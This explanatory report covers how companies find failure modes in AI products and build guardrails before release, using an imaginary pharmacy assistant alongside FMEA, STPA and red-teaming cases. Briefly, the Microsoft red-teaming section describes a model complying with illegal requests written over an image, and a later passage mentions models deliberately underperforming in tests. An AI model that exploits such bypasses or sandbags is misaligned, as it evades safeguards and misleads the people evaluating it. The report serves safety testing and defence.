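# How companies look for failures in AI products before release, and the safeguards they build in

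## What are failure modes, guardrails and safety triggers?

A failure mode is a specific way in which a product can go wrong. A car's brakes can lose pressure or lock, for example, and the two faults need different remedies. AI products also have failure modes, and companies can look for the worst ones before release, estimate how often they will occur, and add protections, commonly called guardrails. A guardrail is any limit around an AI model that prevents harmful outputs or actions. A safety trigger is a guardrail with two parts, a condition to watch for and a response when that condition is met.

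The AI products in this report range from a shop's chatbot to ChatGPT. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some are agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email or changing a database.

### A pharmacy's assistant

A pharmacy chain, for example, might put an AI assistant on its website. Customers ask about their medicines in their own words, and the assistant can reorder their repeat prescriptions. The company that trained the underlying model is the model developer. The chain is the product company, which pays the developer for access to the model over the internet and builds the rest of the assistant itself.

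The chain is imaginary, but products like this exist. Amazon's assistant, Health AI, takes questions such as which allergy medicines are safe with a customer's current prescriptions, and sends renewal requests to a clinician. Amazon set a release gate for Health AI, which is a test a product must pass before it reaches more users. The assistant had to do at least as well as clinicians on safety-critical decisions. The American pharmacy company CVS Health developed its assistant with Google, according to Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026), and planned a staged release, in which a small group of customers would try the assistant before CVS expanded access.

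Three things could go badly wrong at the imaginary chain. A parent asks how much of a painkiller a six-year-old can take, and the assistant gives the adult dose. A doctor cancels a prescription on Monday, and on Wednesday the assistant orders the medicine again. A customer asking about delivery times mentions that they swallowed far too many tablets the night before, and the assistant answers only the question about delivery.

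A failure need not end in harm. The wrong dose on the screen hurts nobody if the parent reads the box first. Safety engineers therefore also use the term "hazard" for a state of the system that leads to harm if circumstances are bad enough. With the cancelled prescription, the hazard is a live order for a medicine that the patient should no longer take. The patient is harmed only if the pharmacist who packs the order misses the mistake and the patient takes the tablets. The chain has little control over what customers do at home, but it can control whether the live order exists. Engineers can search for failures and hazards systematically with two established methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a product part by part, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that pass between the parts.

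### The model and the product around it

The model is only one component of the assistant. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (in *AI Act Documents*), a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission explains that an agent usually counts as a system in this sense because it typically contains at least one general-purpose model and has some kind of interface.

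An example from the pharmacy's assistant shows the other components. A customer types a question about a missed blood pressure tablet. The chain's software adds the customer's prescription record and the medicine's leaflet, then puts standing instructions that the customer never sees at the start ("answer only from the leaflet; refer pregnant customers to a pharmacist"). The software sends all of this to the model, which returns text. A filter checks the text, and the website displays it. If the customer asks for a reorder, the model instead returns a structured request, which an ordinary program called the ordering tool carries out. The system also includes a pharmacist on duty and staff who read a sample of the conversations.

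Real products can have many more parts. Amazon says Health AI has a core agent that talks to patients, sub-agents for particular tasks, "auditor" agents that review conversations as they happen, "sentinel" agents that watch over the system, and ways to connect patients with human clinicians. Different tasks can use different models.

The distinction matters because the same failure can have different causes. The assistant may give a wrong dose because the model misstated a correct leaflet, because the software fetched the leaflet for another strength of tablet, or because the customer's record is out of date. The repeated order could happen even with a flawless model if the doctor's cancellation never reached the copy of the record that the assistant reads, so a company that tests only the model will not find that failure.

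### Where guardrails sit

Companies can place guardrails at several points between the question and the answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes definitions from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sorts guardrails by what they check. Input rails check the customer's message and can reject it or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Retrieval rails check the documents that the software has fetched, and could discard a leaflet for the wrong tablet. Output rails check the answer before the customer sees it. Execution rails check what goes into a tool and what comes out, so the pharmacy could use one to stop an order against a cancelled prescription. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for companies that build on its models, adds a pause for a person to approve or reject a sensitive action.

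Other guardrails take effect before anyone uses the product. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes design-time safeguards, such as data constraints and validation checks, alongside run-time controls. The simplest design-time safeguard is to leave a tool out. If the pharmacy's assistant has a tool for reordering prescriptions but none for changing them, it cannot change one by mistake.

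A safety trigger for overdoses might use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to score each incoming message from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that somebody has taken too much medicine. When the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the chain, say 0.7, the software holds back the normal answer, shows the number of a poison helpline and alerts the pharmacist on duty. OpenAI calls much the same arrangement a "tripwire". In its guardrail software, a tripwire blocks execution unless the product company chooses another response.

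Such a trigger can miss a real emergency that scores below the threshold. It can also raise a false alarm when a harmless message, such as a question about how many tablets come in a box, scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

Better engineering can remove both kinds of error for some rules. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to write any finite text, a guard program that blocks all forbidden outputs and no allowed ones exists if and only if an algorithm can tell, for every possible output, whether it breaks the rule. "Place no order against a prescription marked as cancelled" meets that condition because the software only has to look up one field. "Give no dangerous advice about doses" is harder to check because the danger in a sentence depends on who reads it and what else that person takes,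 and nobody has an algorithm that can judge this for every possible sentence. The proof gives the pharmacy a reason to make as many of its rules as it can checkable in this way. It is not an argument against having guardrails, since it doesn't show how often errors occur in practice.

### Why ordinary software is easier to analyse

The pharmacy's old web form for reorders had a few fields, did the same thing every time, changed only when the chain's programmers changed it, and usually showed an error message when it broke. None of this is reliably true of the assistant. NIST, the American standards institute, listed several of the resulting difficulties in its 2023 AI risk framework, including failure modes that are harder to predict in large pre-trained models, greater opacity, immature testing standards, and trouble working out what to test.

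Asking a language model the same question twice may produce different answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most likely piece, so the answers should be identical.

 

In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same prompts at that setting on two small, older models. Distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, and the figures rose to 57% and 27% when the researchers altered the prompts. Most of the wording stayed the same between repeats, but a single changed digit in a dose can be a serious error. Companies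 also can't always lower the temperature to reduce randomness. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. One correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next customer will get a correct answer too.

The assistant also accepts anything a person can type, so testers cannot try every combination that matters, as they can with a form. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists misspellings, other languages, several questions in one message, and requests as short as the word "returns". A customer who has taken an overdose may write in Polish, with typing errors, and mention the tablets only in passing. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, widens the search but cannot cover every input.

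Changes by the model's supplier can also cause failures. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. If the pharmacy's customers had been sending photographs of medicine labels in those three days, the assistant would have read them less well without any change on the pharmacy's side. Suppliers also retire models, which forces bigger changes. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, or less if safety or compliance requires it, and sets 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-5 dated August 2025. A company that tested its assistant thoroughly on that version has to test again on a replacement after 16 months at most.

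Finally, a wrong answer can look right. A language model produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true, no error message marks the false ones, and most people who ask about a dose do not already know it. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports a test in which models summarised news articles. The 15 best models introduced false information at rates between 1.8% and 5.4%, even though they were given the correct text. The rates may differ for medicine leaflets, and newer models may do better, but at the lowest of these rates, 180 of every 10,000 answers would contain something false.

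### Who can see and fix what

When the model developer and the product company are different firms, neither sees the whole product. In the wrong-dose example, the pharmacy's staff can read the conversation, the standing instructions and the leaflet the software fetched. If it fetched the wrong leaflet, they can correct the search that same day. If the leaflet was right and the model misstated it, only the developer can retrain the model, but the staff can reword the instructions, add an output rail that compares every dose with the leaflet, or switch to another model.

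The developer, by contrast, knows how it trained the model and may see similar errors across many customers' products, but it knows about the pharmacy's records only what the pharmacy sends with each request. To the developer, an order for a cancelled medicine looks the same as a proper one. A third party, the doctor's practice, holds the record of the cancellation.

Product companies also buy models with limited information. Stanford HAI reports that model developers' average score on an index of how much they disclose fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on training data and on what happens after release. Developers also keep sole control of some guardrails. For example, OpenAI runs its own checks on agents' work in supported GPT-6 Astra requests, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. If a pharmacy used the model this way, its assistant could be stopped by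 a trigger that the pharmacy did not build and whose threshold it cannot adjust.

The boundary between model providers and system providers is also moving. In November 2026 OpenAI began selling healthcare configurations that combine its models with software tailored to clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. A pharmacy might otherwise have built the software and index itself. This matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, frameworks such as the AI Act are meant to give the two kinds of provider different obligations.

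### How many failures are on record

The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

These counts depend on how much people report as well as on how much goes wrong. Reporting to the database is voluntary, which the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* names as a source of sampling bias. Human editors review each submission, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI notes that the monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database held for the whole of 2025. In a business survey in the same chapter, the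 share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years, though those that had incidents tended to have more in the second year.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most with no known real-world harm. The Stanford chapter describes three incidents from 2025. Two are scams in which criminals used AI as a tool. In the other, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and violent text soon after an update relaxed its safety filters, and only this one is a product failure in the sense used here. Grok's maker, xAI, is both model developer and product company, and the failure was public within hours because users shared screenshots. By contrast, a wrong dose from a pharmacy's assistant would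 enter the database only if somebody recognised it as wrong, traced it to the assistant and reported it.

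## How can a team work out the worst failures before launch?

The pharmacy chain cannot learn from a wrong dose that nobody recognises or reports, so it has to look for such failures before customers meet them. Klein (2025), speaking to reliability engineers, advised software teams to anticipate their incidents at the design stage. A fix at that stage may mean redrawing a diagram or dropping a feature, while a fix after launch means changing software that thousands of people are using, perhaps after it has hurt one of them. A team can carry out both FMEA and STPA on paper before writing any code.

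### FMEA, part by part

FMEA is the older method. The American armed forces set it out in a 1949 procedure, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The guide recommends the method for AI products. Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, describes its three basic questions: how might the product fail, why would it fail that way, and what would happen as a result?

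At the pharmacy, the team might consist of a programmer, a pharmacist and somebody from customer service. They list the assistant's parts, such as the model, the standing instructions, the copy of the prescription record, the ordering tool and the overdose trigger. For each part, they write down every failure mode they can think of. The model might misstate a dose from a correct leaflet, answer about a different medicine with a similar name, or refuse a question it should answer. Then they add a cause and an effect for each one. The model might misstate a dose because the leaflet prints adult and child doses in adjacent columns, and the worst effect is a fatal overdose.

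Next, the team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen. Detectability measures how hard the failure would be to catch in time, so a high score is bad. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The table shows four example rows with invented scores.

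| Part | Failure mode | Worst effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription record | A doctor's cancellation does not reach the pharmacy's copy | Patient takes a medicine that now harms them | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Overdose trigger | The trigger stays silent when a customer mentions an overdose in passing | Customer dies without help | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
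| Delivery lookup | The assistant gives the wrong delivery day | Customer waits at home for nothing | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Model | The assistant misstates a child's dose | Child dies | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

The team works down the list, chooses a remedy for each row and scores the row again. For instance, if the ordering tool checked the doctor's own record just before each order, the occurrence score in the first row might drop from 3 to 1. The risk priority number would then fall from 192 to 64.

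AI makes two of the scores, occurrence and detectability, harder to set. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, suggests basing occurrence partly on test results, so that a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. That figure helps only if the test measured the failure being scored. The failure rate for children's doses could be much higher than the 6% average across all questions, or most of the failures could be trivial. Ranjith expects detectability scores for AI to be mostly between 6 and 10, because AI failures are often silent. In one example, a model's accuracy falls from 94% to 87% over six months without triggering an alert.

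### When a fatal failure ranks last

The misstated dose comes last in the table, even though it can kill a child. It scores 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, while the wrong delivery day scores 4 × 6 × 5 = 120. A severe failure that is rare or easy to catch can rank below failures that hardly matter, which Renu calls a critical disadvantage of sorting by risk priority number.

The problem comes from multiplying severity scores, which only rank effects. The formula treats a 10 as two and a half times as bad as a 4, but few people would accept that a child's death, scored 10, is two and a half times as bad as a wasted day at home, scored 4.

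One remedy is to rank failures by severity first and use the other two scores only to break ties. The pharmacy's list then starts with the silent overdose trigger, followed by the misstated dose, the lost cancellation and the delivery day. This order is better for a team that wants to find its worst failures.

Ranking by severity first has drawbacks too. In a health product, people can imagine how a fault in almost any part could lead to a death, and if half the rows score 10 for severity, the other two scores still decide their order. A severity-first list also ranks frequent, moderate harms lower, such as a fault that makes hundreds of customers late with their blood pressure tablets.

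Both rankings are only as reliable as their scores. Renu warns that raters can disagree unless the team defines the scales in numbers, for example by agreeing that an occurrence score of 2 means fewer than one case in 100,000 answers. Even a small disagreement can change the ranking. The misstated dose has a detectability score of 4 because an output rail compares every dose with the leaflet. A pharmacist who trusted that check less might enter 7, which would raise the risk priority number from 80 to 140 and rank the failure above the delivery day.

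### Accidents in which every part works

CSIRO warns that FMEA can miss complex failures of the whole system because it works upwards from the parts. The assistant could order a cancelled medicine even if every part worked as designed. Suppose the doctor's practice sends its cancellations to the pharmacy every Friday, as agreed, and the pharmacy's software copies them correctly. If the doctor cancels a prescription on Monday and the assistant orders the medicine on Wednesday, the record will still show the prescription as live.

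Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents like this. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several real examples. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed, but when customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' movement triggered it. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to drag the cars off.

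STPA therefore starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it. It has four stages.

#### Losses and hazards

The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. A loss is anything that the people involved would find unacceptable. The pharmacy might choose three: a customer is physically harmed, a customer's medical information reaches a stranger, or a customer goes without a medicine they need.

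The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as "a patient has an active order for a medicine they should no longer take" or "a customer in an emergency cannot reach a person for help". Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. "The model misreads the record" is a cause, and listing it at this stage would distract the team from other causes of the medicine hazard. They also advise against the word "unsafe", since "the assistant gives unsafe advice" doesn't specify what to prevent.

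A team can turn a hazard into a rule for the product by stating its opposite. If the hazard is a live order for a cancelled prescription, the rule is that no such order may exist. If that rule is broken, a second rule requires somebody to find the order and stop it before the parcel leaves.

#### The control structure

In the second stage, the team draws a diagram of which people and systems give commands to which others, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. At the pharmacy, the doctor's practice issues and cancels prescriptions, the assistant sends orders to the ordering tool, the tool passes them to the dispensary, and the pharmacist on duty can overrule the assistant.

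Any person or program that gives commands relies on a picture of what it controls, which STPA calls a process model. The assistant's process model is what the pharmacy's copy of the record shows, and it stays accurate only if feedback updates it.

Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before the rest of the analysis begins. For instance, it may show that the pharmacist on duty has the authority to cancel an order but no screen that shows which orders the assistant has placed. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes a four-box diagram of a real Google system. The engineers noticed at once that one controller received too little information for the decisions it had to make.

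#### Unsafe commands

Ordering medicine is part of the assistant's job, so the command "place an order" is dangerous only in some circumstances, which the team looks for in the third stage. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or applied for the wrong duration. Here are examples for two of the pharmacy's commands.

| | Order medicine | Alert the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
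| Missing | No order goes out, although the customer asked and has three tablets left | No alert goes out when a customer reports an overdose |
| Wrongly given | An order goes out against a cancelled prescription | An alert goes out for a question about pack sizes |
| Badly timed | The order goes out after the tablets have run out | The alert arrives after the pharmacist has gone home |
| Wrong duration | A monthly repeat continues after the treatment should have ended | The alert disappears from the screen after ten seconds |

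The last row applies only to commands that continue over time. A single order has no duration, but a monthly repeat does.

Leveson and Thomas state that these four categories are provably complete, but the proof does not cover the circumstances. Somebody still has to think of the customer who has just become pregnant, or the patient whose two doctors have prescribed the same medicine under different brand names.

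The handbook also tells analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard already exists. The pharmacist who packs the parcel will usually notice a cancelled prescription, but the assistant still should not order the medicine. In FMEA, by contrast, a good check lowers the detectability score and can move a fatal failure down the list, as the output rail did for the misstated dose.

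#### Loss scenarios

In the last stage, the team looks for the causes of each unsafe command. A wrong picture of the prescription could explain Wednesday's order, and the handbook lists several ways this can arise. The feedback may be wrong, because the practice cancelled the prescription of another patient with the same name. It may be right but overlooked by the model, because the doctor wrote the cancellation in a notes field. It may be late, because the practice sends cancellations only on Fridays. Or it may not exist, because the doctor cancelled by telephone and nobody enters calls in the record. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a better model would help only with the second.

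A correct command can also fail to take effect. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to cancel an order, and the assistant sends the cancellation, but the ordering tool never receives it. If the software assumes the cancellation worked, the assistant tells the customer that the order is cancelled. Leveson and Thomas describe this assumption as a common flaw, especially where no feedback shows whether a command worked. The team can turn the scenario into a requirement that the assistant confirm a cancellation only after the tool has reported it. It can also write a test that cuts the connection to the tool as the assistant sends the cancellation.

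STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Every scenario traces back to a loss, so the team can rank scenarios by how severe the losses are. In a health product, however, many scenarios will trace back to physical harm, and the team will need another way to choose among them.

### What STPA has done at Google

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that, in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented the method and the handbook teaches it, so the claim needs support from people who use STPA but didn't develop it or teach it.

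Google's paper *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) explains the method through an outage the company had in 2021. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping Google's services running.) A program watches how much computing capacity each internal service uses, and cuts the service's quota if it consistently uses less than its share. The unsafe command is to cut a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had put a lot of work into the formula for the new quota, but they had a weaker understanding of the usage figures that went into it.

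In 2021 the program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it didn't alert anyone to the pending cut. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if it held every order for a day so that a pharmacist could object, but didn't show the pharmacist the orders.

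Predicting a new outage is harder than explaining a past one, but Falzone and Sloss also report STPA analyses of some of Google's most complex systems that turned up hundreds of scenarios that had not yet caused an outage. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. Google addressed the scenarios with quick patches and planned redesigns. Nobody can know how many would ever have occurred, and the article does not compare the results with what another method would have found with the same effort. The systems were also mostly infrastructure, not chatbots. Still, the results suggest that STPA can find real design problems in software, which has no parts that wear out or break.

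However, few people start using STPA on their own. Google began teaching it in 2021 with a class of 40, and Holthaus reports that about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended. Most of them enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. Beginners found it especially hard to choose the right level of detail for the diagram, and needed help from someone experienced. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) also see the method's cost, rather than its value, as the main obstacle to its use. That is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim of low cost, and cost would probably be the main obstacle for a pharmacy chain with a handful of programmers too.

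### The Cruise crash

Safeguards give commands too, so they also belong in the analysis. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The taxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* (2023) reports that the taxi then tried to pull over out of the traffic, dragging the pedestrian forward, and stopped on top of them. Rescuers had to free the pedestrian.

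Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In the terms used earlier, this was a safety trigger whose condition was a collision and whose response was to move to the side of the road. Cruise told NHTSA that, in certain circumstances, its collision detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units and estimated that all of them had the defect, which points to a flaw in the cars' shared design.

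An STPA of the taxi would have listed injury as a loss and "the car moves while a person is underneath it" as a hazard. "Pull over" would have been one of the commands in the diagram, and the analysts would have checked it against the four categories. The command could be missing when the car has stopped on a railway crossing, or wrongly given when somebody is lying under the car. It could also come too early, before a remote operator has looked at the camera images, or end too soon, with the car still halfway across a lane.

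The second of these describes the crash, and leads to a rule that the car must not move after a collision until something has confirmed that nobody is under it. The analysts would next ask how the car could break this rule. Perhaps its sensors cannot detect what is on the ground beneath it, or the software loses track of a pedestrian who drops out of view. Requiring the car to always stay still after a collision would also create a hazard, as the railway crossing example shows.

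An FMEA of the same software might easily have listed only "does not detect a collision" and "does not pull over", because the designers intended it to pull over.

This row is easy to write after the crash, so it doesn't prove that Cruise's engineers would have written it in time. But STPA would have required them to ask when pulling over is dangerous, and a person under the car is a plausible answer. Cruise paused its driverless service across the United States later that month.

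The team also needs to work out how the pharmacy's overdose trigger could cause harm, because it replaces the normal answer with a helpline number. If a parent writes that a child has swallowed several tablets, is now struggling to breathe, and has an adrenaline pen that the parent doesn't know how to use, the trigger will work as designed. But the parent will get the helpline number instead of instructions for using the pen.

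### Quicker ways to start

Many product companies will not spend weeks on an analysis, but a team can make a start in an afternoon by imagining that the launch has already failed. Everyone pretends that six months have passed and that the assistant is in the news because it seriously harmed a customer. Each person then writes down alone how it happened. A junior programmer finds it easier to criticise a manager's favourite feature this way, because people are explaining a failure that everyone has already assumed. Writing alone keeps the group from settling on the first idea someone says aloud. The pharmacist may write about a dosing syringe marked in different units from the leaflet, while the person from customer service may remember that many people manage their parents' medicines from their own accounts.

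A team can also get ideas from failures elsewhere. The pharmacy can use the AI Incident Database to find some of the ways other health chatbots have failed, but carmakers have a much fuller record because American law makes them report safety defects. Renu tested whether a chatbot could draft an FMEA from about 247,000 recall reports dating back to 1949.

For child car seats, the database held 1,097 entries with 262 distinct pairs of defect and consequence. Renu gave these to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the ten most common defects, with a failure mode, a cause and a severity rating for each. Renu then had Copilot make a similar list without using the records. The first list was more specific. It separated buckles that fail to engage from buckles that need too much force to release, while the second listed only "defective chest clips". A test with brake lights gave a similar result.

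Renu also analysed the records by hand. The chatbot covered more components but gave only one failure mode for each, while Renu covered fewer in more depth. The chatbot's counts were inaccurate because it counted near-identical descriptions separately. These are impressions from two products, and Renu had also designed the study. The request for the ten most common defects would not suit the pharmacy's purpose, because a rare defect that kills people might not make the top ten. A team that wants to find its worst failures should ask for every defect and sort the list by severity.

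### Hazard analyses written by language models

A language model can also draft an STPA for a product that has no recall records. This helps because the method checks every command against four categories, which is tedious for people. Tetteh and colleagues describe how such drafts go wrong. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or write a rule too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Unless somebody keeps a log, nobody can later trace a line in the analysis to the prompt and the model that produced it.

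They responded by treating the drafting tool as a safety-relevant system and carrying out an STPA on it. The resulting tool lets a model write the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and category, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and broken links between hazards and rules. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

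The study also gave the model 21 written principles, such as not inventing facts and making every rule measurable. In a small adversarial test (n = 20), these raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 principles and a weaker pair recovered 12.

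As a safeguard, a team can ask several models and compare their answers, but the comparison is difficult when models use different names for the same thing. In the study, an early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. A later version matched items by the words they shared and still missed many pairs that a comparison of meaning found.

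For the pharmacy, the slots are probably the most useful idea, since they stop a model from skipping a category unnoticed. But they depend on the diagram, which the model draws without any such help. If it leaves out the doctor's practice, the software creates no slots for the practice's commands, and every existing slot can be full while the cancelled prescription appears nowhere. The automatic checks would not catch this, because they examine the wording and structure of the analysis, not whether it matches how a pharmacy works. A pharmacist still has to read the draft. That is a lot of reading, as the drafts in the study contained between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

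### Failures that nobody imagined

Before launch, the product has no customers, so the team bases its occurrence scores on tests, similar products and opinion. The list of failures depends even more on who is on the team. CSIRO notes that the team's expertise limits FMEA. It also limits STPA, whose categories prompt people to look for dangerous circumstances but don't identify them. Crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver a day's dose at once, but if nobody at the pharmacy knows that some patients crush their tablets, the list will omit the assistant's failure to warn against it. Red teaming can find some of the missing failures because testers see how the product behaves.

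An analysis also goes out of date when the product changes. Holthaus cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and destroyed itself on its first flight. Part of its software had worked in the Ariane 4, but in the new rocket it received a value it could not handle. Similarly, a prompt or filter that worked with the pharmacy's old model may not work with its replacement.

Long experience with these methods does not remove the problem either. Carmakers had used FMEA for decades when airbag inflators made by Takata began to explode in crashes and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. Heat had slowly made the chemical inside the inflators unstable. According to Renu, nobody predicted the failure during design, and it was discovered only after millions of cars were on the road. The recall covered 67 million airbags, and 26 deaths have been reported.

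## How can testing find failures that nobody listed?

Testing can expose a failure that nobody listed, such as the missing warning about crushed tablets. But to find that one, a tester posing as a patient would have to mention crushing, and a pharmacist would have to see what was wrong with the answer. Companies can improve their chances of finding such failures by asking skilled people to make the product fail, and by giving it messages that real customers have written.

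### Red teaming at Microsoft

AI companies borrowed red teaming from computer security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The products included models and complete systems such as copilots and plugins. The red team only looks for failures, and the engineers who build each product have to fix them.

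An operation starts from a possible harm, as STPA does, and works back to the ways somebody could cause it. The team also considers what the product can do and where people will use it. The same model carries more risk when summarising patient records than when helping to write a story.

Simple tricks often worked as well as sophisticated ones. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they laid the instructions over an image. If the pharmacy lets customers send photographs of medicine labels, it needs to test the photographs as well as the typed messages. Another failure came from an outdated component in a video-processing product rather than from a model. An attacker could have used a specially made video file to reach Microsoft's internal systems.

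Red teamers sometimes play ordinary users instead of attackers. In one operation they held long conversations with a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user meets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, although most safety research assumes an attacker. This is true of the pharmacy assistant, because a tired parent may well act on a wrong dose, while a prankster who tricks the assistant into recommending a hundred tablets is unlikely to take them.

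Testers' expertise and languages therefore matter. Microsoft uses language models to grade replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content, but it found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and turned to experts there. It also tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Their safety training was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. It is unclear whether it carries over to languages with less text online, so the pharmacy should still find a tester who writes Polish.

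In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found that people use the term "red teaming" for very different activities. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". The eight lessons and five case studies in Microsoft's account show that red teamers find real failures, but they do not fully answer this criticism because they include no estimate of how many failures red teamers miss.

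### From one bad reply to a repeatable test

When a tester gets a harmful reply, the team still doesn't know why it happened or how often similar messages would produce it. People will also disagree about whether some replies are harmful. Repeating prompts helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because a single picture of a female secretary wouldn't have shown a pattern.

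At the pharmacy, a tester might ask how much painkiller to give "my little one, she's 20 kilos" and receive the adult dose. The team would save the message and the rest of the model's input, including the leaflet and the standing instructions. A pharmacist would then define a correct answer as one that gives the leaflet's dose for that weight or asks for the child's age. Next, the team would write variants of the message that contain spelling mistakes, are in Polish, give the weight in pounds, or also ask about delivery. It might run 20 variants 50 times each and find the wrong dose in 30 of the 1,000 replies.

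After a programmer changes the instructions, the team runs the test again. It should also repeat its older tests, because a model that has become more careful about children's doses may start refusing to answer adults. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of testing and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Hiding some of the variants from the programmer also helps, because the programmer might otherwise fix only the wordings in the test. The pharmacy then adds the finished test to a collection that it runs whenever the model, the instructions or the leaflets change.

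Failures in real use can become tests in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during staff use in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. According to OpenAI, better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The company also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

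### What outside testers receive

A company's staff may share its blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. Independent laboratories run their own tests of abilities such as hacking and deception. Other reviewers check OpenAI's methods when an experiment is too expensive to repeat. Specialists try the model on problems from their own work and rate its answers. For instance, a panel of biologists judged how much help a model would give a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

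Outside laboratories can receive early versions of a model before its release, along with some of OpenAI's own results. Those that test for biological or hacking risks have received versions both with and without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every dangerous question. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, which can reveal that it is deliberately doing badly. Testers who see only an early version cannot know whether later training changed the result. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

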